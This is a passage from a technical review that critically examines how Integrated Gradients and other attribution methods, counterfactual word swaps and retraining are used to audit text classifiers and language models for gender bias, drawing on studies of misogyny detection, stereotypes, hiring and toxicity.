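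One abusive tweet suggests a cause for IG's failures. The classifier correctly gave it a 90% probability of being misogynous, yet IG gave all seven tokens, including the slur, negative scores. By completeness, if these scores add up to the full difference in output, the output was higher for the baseline than for the tweet. If IG explained the probability and the markers stayed fixed, the classifier must have given the zero baseline a probability above 90%. The original scores would then add up to between −0.10 and 0, and the rescaling would have made them at least ten times larger. The scores might be arithmetically correct but useless, because they compare the tweet with a baseline that the classifier scored as even more misogynous. Positive scores on the markers or numerical integration errors could also explain the pattern. Attanasio and colleagues report neither the baseline's output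 nor a completeness gap, which would have distinguished these cases.

They conclude that gradient-based methods are unreliable for this task and recommend SHAP and SOC. The evidence is thin, consisting of seven texts (two of them edited versions of others), one classifier per language and one set of IG settings. The erasure test also favours SHAP and SOC because they too work by hiding words. Even so, erasing "woman" changed the probability by 48 points, and a method that gives a word with such a large effect the wrong sign has failed to give an auditor what they need, whatever the cause.

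### Words that annotators chose

*Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations* (Jeyaraj and Delany, 2025) used people's judgements as the standard. The researchers trained BERT on 789 short texts to recognise gender stereotypes and tested it on 2,029 others. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.71. Crowd workers then highlighted the words that made them consider a text stereotypical. The researchers kept 1,371 correctly classified texts with three valid annotations each.

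The Jaccard index measures agreement between the annotators' words and a method's words. It is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. If the annotators' set is "woman" and "cook", and a method's set is those two words plus "home" and "always", the agreement is 2/4, or 50%. The table gives the average agreement for words that at least two annotators chose and for words that all three chose.

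| Method | Chosen by at least two | Chosen by all three |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 32.4% | 23.9% |
| SHAP | 37.6% | 11.7% |
| IG | 36.5% | 26.2% |
| Attention | 37.9% | 17.3% |

Jeyaraj and Delany report that LIME was best at picking out explicit gender words, though it still picked far fewer than the annotators did. This is hard to reconcile with the right-hand column, where IG ranks first. In the published frequency chart, "woman", "men", "man" and "male" make up 84% of the words that all three annotators chose, so a method that is good at finding explicit gender words should do well in that column.

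The way the researchers counted words may explain the discrepancy. They also state that 87% of the words in this set are not gendered, which fits the chart only if they counted each distinct word once, however often it occurred. In that case, LIME may have picked more varied gender words without picking "woman" more often. If they counted the methods' words in the same way, their finding that over 95% of those words were not gendered is weak evidence of how often IG highlighted "woman".

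The methods rarely picked pronouns such as "he" and "she", which the researchers call interesting. But they had discarded the scores of stop words beforehand, and standard lists of stop words include these pronouns, so this result doesn't show that the classifier ignored the pronouns.

SHAP, IG and attention agreed with one another on 93% to 96% of the words, far more than methods usually do. The set-up may also explain this agreement. The researchers counted a word as influential if its score exceeded a threshold. They tuned the threshold separately for each method to best match the annotators' choices. If the thresholds were so low that nearly every remaining word counted as influential, the methods would agree almost regardless of their scores.

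### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it matches what people expect, and faithful if it reflects what the model computes. The annotators in the stereotype study marked the words that made the text a stereotype for them, without seeing the classifier, so agreement with them measures plausibility. It would be evidence of faithfulness only if the classifier relied on the same words as people do, and an audit is supposed to find out whether it does.

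Agreement with annotators may have little to do with the model. For example, a simple rule could highlight "woman", "men", "man" and "male" wherever they occur, without running any classifier. These four words make up 84% of the words that all three annotators chose, so the rule's agreement with the annotators would probably be much higher than IG's 26%. The rule would give a plausible explanation of any classifier trained on these texts, even one that ignores all four words.

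Jeyaraj and Delany's results for other tasks suggest the same conclusion. Their film-review classifier was more accurate than their stereotype classifier, with an F1 score of 0.87 for positive reviews and 0.88 for negative ones. But IG's agreement with the annotators was only 12% for positive reviews and 8% for negative ones, compared with 54% for hate speech. It seems unlikely that IG describes the film-review classifier so much less faithfully than the hate-speech classifier. Annotators also disagreed with one another more about the film reviews, and hate speech contains obvious marker words that both people and methods like IG pick.

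Judging explanations by their plausibility can even hinder an audit. A person asked to find misogyny in "You are a smart woman" would highlight nothing, while a faithful explanation has to highlight "woman". Attanasio and colleagues call the high SHAP score for "woman" plausible because it matches earlier findings about biased classifiers. Here they judge plausibility by what an expert expects of the model, but for the abusive tweets they judge it by what a reader expects of the text. They used no outside annotators, so the expectations were their own.

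Plausible explanations are useful to a moderator deciding whether to trust a classifier's decision, who needs the highlighted words to make sense. But high agreement with annotators is no reason to believe that a low score for "she" means the classifier relies little on that word.

### Hiring

Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, retrained a model after removing the words that IG had identified. They used FairCVdb, which contains 24,000 synthetic CVs with biographies taken from the data of De-Arteaga and colleagues. Each CV has a fair score, based on the candidate's competencies and sector, and a biased score that is lower for women. The model processed the biography with BERT or RoBERTa, combined the result with seven competencies, and predicted the score. IG works the same way for a numeric score like this one as it does for a class.

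For IG, they used a row of padding tokens as the text baseline and zeros as the baseline for the competencies. They took the 20 most relevant tokens in each CV and counted how often each token appeared among them, separately for men and women in each of four sectors. After filtering out stop words, adverbs and some verbs, they kept the 30 most frequent tokens for each of the eight groups.

Most of the words described the sector, as they should. The lists also contained gender words that De-Arteaga and colleagues had removed by hand, and some possible proxies. With both models, "children" was on the list for women in education but not the list for men. "Husband" appeared for women in education with BERT, and "family" for women in healthcare with BERT and in legal jobs with RoBERTa. The researchers replaced the suspicious words and all names with the mask token and retrained the model on the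 biased scores. The table describes the shortlist of 500 candidates with the highest predicted scores. It shows the share of the shortlist who were women, and the share of the 500 candidates with the highest fair scores who were on the shortlist.

| Model | Training | Women on the shortlist | Best candidates included |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fair scores | 51.4% | 78.2% |
| BERT | Biased scores | 30.6% | 71.2% |
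| BERT | Biased scores, words masked | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| RoBERTa | Fair scores | 52.2% | 75.2% |
| RoBERTa | Biased scores | 33.0% | 69.8% |
| RoBERTa | Biased scores, words masked | 51.0% | 73.0% |

Masking clearly worked, but the experiment can't show how much IG contributed. Names and pronouns are the strongest signs of gender in a biography, and they can be found without IG. FairCVdb also includes versions of the biographies without explicit gender words. Training on those versions with the biased scores would have shown how much of the improvement came from masking "children", "husband" and the other words that IG helped to find.

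The word lists are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they are based on how often a token was among the top 20. "Children" could be on the women's list only because it occurs more often in women's biographies. Peña and colleagues publish no attribution scores for the words, before or after masking, so it is unknown whether "children" raised or lowered the predicted score, or whether the retrained model came to rely on other proxies instead.

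They write that the retrained systems have no gender information left to exploit. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, give reason to doubt this. They trained classifiers to predict gender from the same collection, using nine ways of turning biographies into numbers. The classifiers were right at least 96.9% of the time with the original biographies, and 74.5% to 80.2% of the time with names, pronouns and titles removed. Masking a few more words would probably reduce this further, but not to 50%.

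Kumar, Grosz and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Words in Job Advertisements Responsible for Gender Bias*, looked for bias in the advertisement instead of the CV. Their BERT model reads an advertisement together with a candidate's biography and predicts how well they match. They ran IG twice for each pair, with the original biography and with one in which they had swapped "he" for "she", "Bob" for "Alice" and so on. The baseline was a blank input of the same length. For each word $w$ in the advertisement they computed

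$$t_w = \lvert \mathrm{IG}_w(\text{original}) - \mathrm{IG}_w(\text{swapped})\rvert$$

They then normalised these differences, gave more weight to highly ranked candidates, and flagged the words with the highest totals. For nurses, the flagged words included "nurse", "residents" and "shifts", and for software engineers "software", "team" and "code". Few of the flagged words were on a list of gendered words that social psychologists had compiled for job advertisements. Software advertisements contained an average of 6.0 flagged words and 4.5 words from the psychologists' list, but only 0.2 words in both groups.

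Kumar and colleagues infer that what makes an advertisement sound gendered to people differs from what causes bias in the ranking model. But the procedure may mainly find words that matter for the match. If a swap changes every score by 10%, a word with a score of 0.5 changes by 0.05 and a word with a score of 0.05 by only 0.005, so the job words rank highest. Replacing "Bob" with another man's name would show how much the scores change when the gender stays the same.

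The softmax normalisation also hides the size of the changes. The model's output lies between 0 and 1, so the differences are usually small. In an advertisement of 300 words where one word changes by 0.2, another by 0.02 and the rest not at all, the two words get 0.0041 and 0.0034 after the softmax, so a tenfold difference shrinks to 20%.

In a follow-up, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Job Ranking Systems Using Job Advertisement Neutrality*, Kumar, Masoudian and colleagues (2025) used such words to correct a model that recommends jobs to candidates. They reordered each candidate's top ten advertisements to favour those with less biased wording, as measured by 20 flagged words per occupation. With BERT, the gap in ranking quality between men and women fell from 0.117 to 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1, and overall quality rose from 0.812 to 0.870. But swapping a candidate's gender still changed quality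 by an average of 0.025, compared with 0.027 before the reordering. The flagged words were therefore useful for ranking, but there is little evidence that a candidate's pronouns affected the result through them.

### What the word list leaves out

The audits define gender words differently. Kumar and colleagues (2023) swapped six pairs of words. *An Explainable Approach to Understanding Gender Stereotype Text* (Jeyaraj and Delany, 2024), which used SHAP and attention, counted pronouns, words ending in "-man" or "-woman", and terms such as "mother" and "actress" from a United Nations language guide. Peña and colleagues picked out proxies without a fixed list, choosing words that seemed irrelevant to the job or linked to gender.

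The choice of which words to count as gender-related can change the result a lot. Suppose the absolute scores in a biography add up to 5.0, including 0.8 for "she", 0.5 for "husband" and 0.4 for "children". Gender words then account for 16% of the attribution if the list contains only pronouns, 26% if it also contains kinship terms such as "husband", and 34% if it includes "children" as well.

A list of gender-related words also has to match the model's tokens. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) applied SHAP to a classifier of sexist tweets. The highest-scoring tokens included "women" (0.39), the fragment "fem" (0.33) and "Wife" with a capital letter (0.29). A search for "wife" and "feminist" could miss "Wife" and "fem".

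Some researchers derive the list of gender-related words from data instead. *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity* (2022) describes a gradient-based method that learns how much gender information each word carries. The highest weights went to "she", "her" and "woman", but also to "social", "architecture" and "cheated", which few people would have put on a list. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), researchers removed explicit gender words from letters, trained models to predict the applicant's gender from the remaining text, and used SHAP to find the words that contributed to the predictions. A hiring model may use only some of these words, so an auditor still has to score them in that model.

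Even a complete list of gender-related words can't reveal a cause that isn't a particular word. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) audited models that predict anxiety in children from clinical notes, using LIME to examine individual words. The models missed anxiety more often in girls, with a false negative rate 9% higher than for boys. Names and pronouns may have contributed, but boys' notes were also about 500 words longer on average, and the researchers think differences in the amount of information in the notes are a likely cause. If so, the models could miss anxiety more often in girls even if no word had a suspicious score.

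### From a suspicious word to a second test

Audits often present a few striking texts, but such texts can be found even when the scores are random. Suppose "woman" occurs in 200 test tweets and its IG scores are normally distributed noise around zero. About four or five of the scores will be more than two standard deviations above zero, and those tweets, printed in colour, would look like strong evidence of bias. Audits can avoid this problem by choosing the texts at random before computing any scores, or by reporting the scores for all 200 tweets.

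A control word also helps, because attribution methods may wrongly highlight gender words in tasks such as toxicity detection, as *GECOBench* warns. *A Tale of Pronouns* (2023), a study of translation models, used IG to measure how much the pronouns in the source sentence contributed to the translation of an occupation. It also reported the score of the sentence's first word, "The", for comparison. The audits of misogyny, stereotypes and hiring had no such control.

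The best argument for these audits is that even unreliable scores can be useful if someone checks the words they point to. IG scores every word in a text with one calculation, and a person can read the result in seconds. In the tweet that insulted a boy, all the methods gave some positive credit to the pieces of a vulgar word. Attanasio and colleagues then looked at every test tweet containing that word. The classifier wrongly labelled 93% of the harmless ones as misogynous, compared with 49% of harmless tweets overall. These error rates don't depend on whether the scores were right. In a similar check, replacing "Ann" with "David" lowered the predicted probability of misogyny from 53% to 14%.

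This defence applies to false alarms, which require one more test, but not to words that IG misses. An auditor looking for words that push a classifier towards "misogynous" would not have followed up a score of −0.20 for "woman". Explicit gender words are few enough that an auditor can erase or swap each one, whatever its score, instead of depending on IG to find them.

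## Checking the scores against swapping and removing gender words

An auditor can also check for reliance on gender words without an attribution method, by changing the words and measuring how the output changes. The table lists three common ways to do this.

| Intervention | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the gender words for those of another gender | Whether the classifier treats the two versions of a text differently | Other signs of gender stay in the text |
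| Mask or delete a gender word (occlusion) | What the word adds to the rest of the text | The remaining text may be ungrammatical, or may still reveal the gender |
| Remove all gender words and retrain | Whether a classifier can do the task without them | The result describes a new classifier |

### Editing a text without breaking it

"Her" can correspond to "his" or "him", so swapping pronouns in English takes more than a list of word pairs. A program that replaces every "her" with "his" turns "Her patients trust her" into "His patients trust his" instead of "His patients trust him", and the classifier may react to the mistake. Changing only the pronoun in "her husband" gives "his husband", which also changes the person's apparent sexual orientation. Some sentences, such as "She gave birth to twins", have no natural male version. Replacing "Ann" with "David" can change a person's apparent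 age or ethnicity as well as their gender, but averaging over several names of each gender reduces this problem.

Swapping only some of the gender words in a text can hide a classifier's reliance on them. If a single female word is enough to affect the classifier, replacing "she" has no effect in a biography that also contains "her" and "waitress", so the auditor should swap all the gender words together. But if the text also mentions a male colleague, a complete swap changes his gender as well.

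Occlusion also misses gender words when other words repeat the same information. Deleting "she" from "She operates at the hospital" leaves a fragment, so the measured effect includes the classifier's reaction to a broken sentence. A mask token keeps the sentence intact, but a masked word followed by "and her husband" still probably refers to a woman. A control edit helps with both swaps and occlusion. If replacing "hospital" with "clinic" changes the output as much as replacing "she" with "he", the pronoun's effect is not unusual.

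Retraining without gender words shows whether they are needed for the task, but it is weak evidence about whether the original classifier used them. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that accuracy stayed roughly the same when they removed names, pronouns and titles from their biographies, even though swapping those words had changed some of the original classifiers' predictions. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the original classifiers did not use those words.

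### Comparing scores with the effects of swaps

The impossibility theorem means that IG's axioms can't guarantee that its scores predict the effect of a swap, but the scores may still do so in ordinary trained classifiers. Wang and colleagues ran the largest test of this. They chose comments that mention a race, gender or religion from Civil Comments and Jigsaw, two collections of online comments labelled for toxicity. For gender, they used a list of 222 female words and a list of 222 male words, and left out comments that contained words from both. This makes the swaps cleaner but excludes the many texts that mention both women and men.

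They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and prompted three language models (Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) to classify comments as toxic or not. They left out models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the attribution methods attributed the answer mostly to the reasoning instead of the comment.

For each comment $x$ about a group $g$, they computed its individual unfairness:

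$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \left\lvert f_{\hat y}(x) - \frac{1}{\lvert G\rvert - 1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{\hat y}\big(x^{(g')}\big)\right\rvert$$

Here $\hat y$ is the class the model predicts for the original comment, $f_{\hat y}$ is the probability of that class, $G$ is the set of groups, and $x^{(g')}$ is the comment rewritten to refer to group $g'$. With two genders, individual unfairness is the absolute change in probability after a swap. In the invented surgeon classifier, swapping "she" for "he" raised the probability from 0.690 to 0.881, so the individual unfairness of that text is 0.191. With three religions, the formula averages the probabilities for the two swapped versions before comparing them with the original, so a rise for one religion can cancel out a fall for the other.

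Wang and colleagues then computed the gender-word reliance score of each comment (or its equivalent for race and religion) using 16 variants of attribution methods, and measured how closely the scores correlated with individual unfairness. They calculated the correlation separately for each combination of group and predicted class, then averaged the absolute values. Because the values are absolute, even meaningless scores would produce an average of about 0.08, rather than zero, with 100 comments in each combination.

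The table shows some of the results for race on Civil Comments. "Norm" and "mean" are the two ways the researchers reduced a token's embedding scores to one number. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP, and DecompX traces each token's contribution through the layers of a BERT-type model. The last column gives comprehensiveness, which is how many percentage points the predicted class's probability falls when the top-scoring words are masked.

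| Method | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, norm | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.81 |
| IG, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.68 |
| Gradient, norm | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.82 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.16 |
| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 5.99 |
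| DecompX | 0.40 | – | 16.08 |

The researchers report the same general pattern for gender, with occlusion and norm-based scores doing better than mean-based ones. They also found it in a smaller test in which the models classified the sentiment of 1,000 tweets about women or men. The correlations are moderate. A correlation of 0.57 means that IG's norm-based scores account for about a third of the variation in swap effects, and a correlation of 0.25 means that they account for about 6%.

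A method's comprehensiveness was a poor guide to how well it tracked swaps. DecompX had the best comprehensiveness on BERT but a correlation of only 0.40, and mean-based IG beat norm-based IG on comprehensiveness but did worse on swaps. Wang and colleagues point out that comprehensiveness depends on the scores of all the words, while the correlation depends only on those of the group words, and that masking a word differs from replacing it. Doing well on deletion tests is therefore not enough reason to choose a method for a gender audit.

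### Why norms and occlusion did better

The weak results for mean-based scores also apply to sums, the default recommended earlier for statements about direction. Each sum is the mean multiplied by the number of embedding dimensions, and multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change a correlation.

Wang and colleagues suggest that mean-based scores do worse because they have to get the direction of each word's effect right, which norms and attention don't. The test also puts signed scores at a disadvantage, since individual unfairness measures only the size of a change. Suppose a method gives the gender words in four comments scores of +0.4, −0.4, +0.1 and −0.1, and swapping the words changes the probability by 20, 20, 5 and 5 points. The sizes of the scores are exactly proportional to the effects, but the correlation between the signed scores and the effects is zero.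 Taking the absolute values of the scores first would raise it to 1.

This is probably only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues tried absolute values for occlusion, and the correlation hardly changed (from 0.62 to 0.66 on BERT and from 0.27 to 0.26 on Qwen3-4B). They don't report mean-based IG with absolute values, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. Positive and negative scores within one embedding can also cancel when they are combined into a total, and taking absolute values afterwards can't undo that.

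Occlusion has a built-in advantage in this check because it works much like a swap. Both use the classifier's output for the original comment. Occlusion compares it with the output for a masked version, and swapping compares it with the output for a rewritten version. IG's scores depend on gradients at many points far from either version.

Some of the correlation may come from the classifier's confidence instead of its reliance on group words. Suppose a swap lowers the logit by 0.2 in each of two comments. The probability falls by 5 percentage points in the first comment, where it started at 0.50, but by only 0.2 points in the second, where it started at 0.99. The gradient of the probability is also about 25 times smaller in the second comment for every word, including "the". If the attribution methods explained the probability, gradient norms would therefore correlate with swap effects even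 if they contained no specific information about gender. To test this, one could correlate the scores of neutral control words with the same swap effects, or repeat the comparison with logits.

In one check, Wang and colleagues computed the reliance scores from only five pronouns ("he", "his", "him", "she" and "her") but still used the full word lists for the swaps. The correlations hardly changed. They reasonably find this reassuring, since no auditor can list every gender word. But one would expect the same result if the scores mostly reflected confidence, because the choice of words to score would then matter little.

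Even moderate correlations can help in deciding which texts to examine. The researchers sorted 4,000 race-related predictions from Qwen3-4B by gradient norm. In the top half, a swap changed the probability by 5.02 points on average, compared with 0.09 points in the bottom half. Asking Qwen3-4B whether stereotypes or bias had influenced each answer was much less useful. The output was yes for only 86 of the 4,000 predictions, and a swap changed those by 0.065 points on average. Using a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to judge the same predictions worked better. A swap changed the 399 it flagged by 4.42 points on average and the rest by 2.35.

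In a small study with six annotators and 48 race-related comments, the researchers also tested whether people could use the explanations to judge bias. Ratings based on absolute occlusion scores correlated with the true swap effects at 0.43, and ratings based on signed scores at 0.34. The study didn't include IG.

An auditor can measure the effect of a swap directly with one extra run of the classifier, whereas IG took about 1.8 seconds per comment and 102 GB of memory on Qwen3-4B. Comparing IG scores with swap effects is therefore more useful for checking IG than for estimating those effects. If the two agree, IG's scores are somewhat more credible for words that have no counterpart to swap in, such as "children".

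### A small effect of gender in BERT

The gender results for BERT are limited because gender had little effect on the classifier. On Civil Comments, swapping the gender words changed the standard BERT classifier's probability by an average of 0.66 points, compared with 3.17 points for race. RoBERTa's averages were similar, at 0.60 for gender and 2.56 for race. On Jigsaw, BERT's averages were 0.36 for gender and 2.02 for race.

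A correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the effects, so the correlation with the scores would be the same if every swap had a hundredth of its measured effect. A high correlation for gender in BERT would therefore show that a method can sort small effects by size, but an auditor can't assume that the method would work as well in a classifier that relies heavily on gender. Some of the 0.66 points may also come from the editing itself, because almost any change to a comment moves the output slightly. Wang and colleagues report no control edits to measure this.

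The average could also come from a few large effects. An average change of 0.66 points over 4,000 comments could mean that every comment changed by 0.66 points, or that 40 comments changed by 66 points and the rest not at all. The second case would be much more serious for the people mentioned in those 40 comments, and the auditor would need the full distribution to detect it.

The prompted language models are a better test for gender. Swapping gender words changed the probability by 2.41 points in Qwen3-4B, 2.94 in Llama3.2-3B and 3.40 in Qwen3-8B, about as much as swapping race words did. Norm-based gradient methods did best on Qwen3-4B, so BERT isn't the only evidence that they can detect gender effects.

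### Why the scores failed to rank models

Average reliance scores were less reliable than swaps for ranking versions of a model by fairness. For the prompted language models, swaps on the validation comments (500 for gender on Civil Comments) perfectly predicted the ranking on the test comments, but there were only four versions to rank, so a random ordering would have a 1 in 24 chance of being correct.

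The seven versions of BERT were also hard to rank on gender because their average swap effects were so similar. The effects ranged from 0.42 to 0.98 points, and the standard version differed from one of the others by only 0.01.

A more basic problem is that scores compare a word with the baseline, while swaps compare it with another word. One of the debiasing methods adds a copy of every training text with the group words swapped. This teaches the classifier to treat "she" and "he" alike, but not to ignore them. The table uses two invented bag-of-words classifiers to show how this could mislead an auditor.

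| Classifier | Score of "she" | Score of "he" | Mean absolute score | Effect of a swap on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Trained with swapped copies | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average scores make the second classifier look worse, although swapping the pronouns has no effect on it. This offset matters less within a single classifier because it is the same in every text.

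Neither the scores nor the swaps predicted which model would have the smallest gap in error rates between groups. Even measuring that gap directly on the 500 validation comments did no better than chance, possibly because there were too few comments. If they include 30 toxic comments about women and 30 about men, and the classifier misses half of them, the gap has a standard error of about 13 points, which is larger than the 12-point gap between women and men in the standard BERT classifier.

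Swap effects and group gaps can move in opposite directions. For race, training BERT with swapped copies reduced the average swap effect from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but the gap between groups in the share of toxic comments missed grew from 10 to 18 points.

### When "she" scores zero

Suppose a bag-of-words classifier for surgeons has a bias term of −0.5 and weights of +1.5 for "operates", −1.2 for "children" and zero for all pronouns. Every surgeon's biography contains "operates" once. A biography without "children" gets a logit of 1.0 and a probability of 0.73, so the classifier labels it correctly. Adding "children" once lowers the logit to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, which makes the label wrong. If the word occurs once in 40% of the women's biographies and 10% of the men's, the classifier correctly labels 60% of the women and 90% of the men.

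"She" and "he" have IG scores of zero in every text, and swapping or masking them has no effect. IG gives "children" a score of −1.2 wherever it occurs, for both women and men. The difference between the groups appears only when the auditor also accounts for how often the word occurs. Averaged over all biographies in each group, with a score of zero where the word is missing, "children" contributes −0.48 for women and −0.12 for men.

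An auditor can make this comparison for every word in the vocabulary. If the model's output for the baseline is the same for all texts, completeness ensures that the differences between the two groups' averages add up, over all words, to the difference between the groups' average logits. This is a good use of IG, and swaps can't replace it because they require a list of gender words. However, it requires knowing each person's gender, and it explains the gap in average logits, which may differ from the gap in correct predictions.

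The three classifiers that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained on real biographies have a similar problem. Two were logistic regressions, one using a bag of words and the other the average of the words' embeddings. The third was a recurrent neural network, which reads a text word by word. For 28 occupations, the researchers correlated the gap in true positive rates (women minus men) with the share of women in each occupation. They did this before and after removing names, pronouns and titles and retraining the classifiers.

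| Classifier | Predictions changed by a swap | Correlation of gap with share of women, all words | Correlation after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 5.5% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged embeddings | 12.2% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 4.6% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

All three classifiers tended to recognise women better in occupations with many women, and men better in occupations with many men. Removing the explicit gender indicators made the gaps smaller, but some were still very large, and the pattern remained. The researchers deleted first names from the swapped biographies instead of replacing them, so some predictions in the swap test may have changed because the name was missing.

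The swaps still show where gender words change the predicted occupation. Of the female rappers whom the bag-of-words classifier labelled correctly only after the swap, it had originally labelled 14.7% as models. Of the male paralegals it labelled correctly only after the swap, it had originally labelled 7.1% as attorneys.

Training the recurrent network without pronouns also made it pay more attention to "women" in every occupation and, to a lesser extent, to "wife" and "husband". More surprisingly, when tested on biographies that included "she", it paid much more attention to that word than the original network did. It had never encountered "she" during this training, but its word embeddings came from a much larger collection of texts and already placed "she" near other female words. Removing pronouns from the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that the classifier ignores them. Attention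 is only indirect evidence, so swapping gender words in the retrained network's input would have been a better test.

### Differences among women

Even a classifier that recognises men and women equally often can favour women whose biographies resemble men's. In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) tested for this with the same biographies. They removed names, pronouns and titles, then trained a model to predict from the remaining words whether a biography had used "she" or "he", which it did correctly 68% of the time. They used its predicted probability of "she" to measure how closely a biography follows the norms for women in this collection.

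For each occupation, they correlated this measure with the occupation classifier's probability, using only the women's biographies. A negative correlation for surgeons would mean that the classifier gives a higher probability of being a surgeon to women whose biographies read more like men's. They then correlated these per-occupation correlations with the share of women in each occupation. A high value means that the classifier gives higher probabilities to masculine biographies in occupations dominated by men and to feminine ones in occupations dominated by women.

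One common way to make a classifier fairer is to give women and men different thresholds for a positive decision. The table shows results for classifiers adjusted this way. The last column uses a measure of femininity based only on words that aren't typical of the occupation.

| Classifier | Gap between women and men | Norm correlation | Norm correlation without occupation words |
|---|---|---|---|
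| Bag of words | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Averaged embeddings | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| BERT | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |

The thresholds removed the gap between the groups but left the norm correlation unchanged, because they keep the women in the same order. The effect is convincing for the two simpler classifiers, since much of it remains without the occupation words, but it disappears for BERT. BERT may have responded mostly to words that legitimately describe the job, or the stricter measure, which predicted gender correctly only 61% of the time, may have been too weak to detect the effect.

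Cheng and colleagues also looked at the weights of two bag-of-words classifiers for the six occupations with the largest gender imbalance, which included surgeon, nurse and software engineer. "Miss", "mom", "wife", "mother" and "husband" had large weights in the classifier with separate thresholds. "Girls", "women", "daughter", "sister" and "female" were among the words with large weights in a pair of classifiers trained separately for women and men. Most of these words state a gender, but none was on the list of words to remove. A word could be listed for one approach even if its weight there was only a little over 70% of its weight in the other, so the lists don't clearly separate the two approaches, and "mother" is on both.

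Scores on pronouns can't reveal this kind of bias, because the pronouns had already been removed. An auditor could instead use a separate model to find the words that best predict gender, then add up those words' IG scores in the occupation classifier and compare the totals among women as well as between women and men.

### Job titles that reveal gender

CVs usually don't contain "she" or "he", so gendered job titles can matter more than pronouns. In *Invisible Signals*, Buyreu Real (2025) trained transformer classifiers to infer gender and other personal characteristics from more than 900 real CVs. For each characteristic, he ran twelve experiments that included or left out different categories of words, such as occupations, places, skills and proper nouns. The classifiers could reliably infer gender, mainly from words related to occupations, and even a single title such as "waitress" could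 reveal it. They could not infer religion or sexual orientation, possibly because the CVs contained too few clues or too few people from some groups.

A hiring tool may not use this information, so an auditor would have to test the tool itself. This is easy for "waitress", because replacing it with "waiter" changes only the gender, while deleting it would also remove relevant work experience. The IG score for "waitress" reflects both gender and work experience. The difference between the scores of "waitress" and "waiter" in otherwise identical CVs gives a rough idea of how much is due to gender.

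"Nurse" has no such counterpart. If a hiring tool gives the word a negative score for a management job, it may have learned that nurses rarely become managers, or it may be using the word as a sign that the applicant is a woman. Neither swapping the word nor computing its IG score can distinguish between these explanations.

### Gender knowledge and gender bias inside a model

A possible way around this problem is to look for components inside the model that handle stereotypes but not the meaning of gender words. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) tested whether two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B, have such components. They wrote prompts in which gender follows from the meaning of a word, such as "The sister is nice, isn't", and prompts in which it follows only from a stereotype, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't". In both cases, they checked whether the model continued with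 "she".

They first used a variant of IG to score the connections between a model's components, with an altered prompt as the baseline. For each type of prompt, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's behaviour. The sets for stereotypes and for factual gender overlapped a lot. In Llama, the connections found with stereotype prompts about a person's gender were enough to fully reproduce the model's behaviour on prompts where a pronoun already gave the gender.

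They then used IG to find the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers, and switched them off by setting their values to zero. The table shows the average probability Llama gave to the expected answer.

| Neurons switched off | Stereotyped answer | Factually correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| 10 | 63.6% | 90.1% |
| 50 | 47.0% | 79.9% |

Switching off 50 neurons made stereotyped answers less likely, but it also damaged the model's correct association of "sister" with female. Much of the lost probability in the stereotype prompts went to neutral answers such as "person", which rose from 3.4% to 29.2%. Veloso and Schütze warn that this would count as a success on a benchmark that tests only stereotypes, and the damage would go undetected.

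They describe stereotypes and factual gender as severely entangled, but the stereotyped answers lost about 30% of their probability and the correct ones about 13%, which suggests that the two are partly separable. They also chose the neurons without checking whether factual answers needed them, and a more selective choice might do less damage to those answers. Some overlap is unavoidable in this test because both kinds of prompt call for the same answers. A neuron that helps the model produce "she" will matter for both. One of the OLMo neurons they examined directly affects the probabilities of "she", "her" and "woman".

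Both models were completing prompts, and a classifier trained on biographies may separate stereotypes from factual gender better or worse than they do. An auditor could test this by switching off the neurons with the highest IG scores for gender words, then measuring how much a pronoun swap still changes the predicted occupation and how well the classifier can still tell which person in a biography "she" refers to. If the swap's effect and this ability both decrease, a high score on those neurons, like a high score on "she", doesn't prove bias.

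## Training a classifier to put less weight on gender words

Besides switching off neurons in a finished model, a developer can also train the classifier so that gender words get low attribution scores. If IG measures reliance on these words, lowering their scores should make the predictions less biased, so experiments with this kind of training also test IG.

### A penalty on attribution scores

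In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) trained a small neural network at Google to detect toxic comments while putting less weight on identity words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "teenage". With ordinary training, the network gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" only 0.085. IG attributed most of the 0.915 to "gay". Because the experiment used a list of identity words like these, it is only indirect evidence about "she" and "he".

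Training normally minimises a loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. Liu and Avci added the squared IG scores of the identity words:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_{i \in I} a_i^2$$

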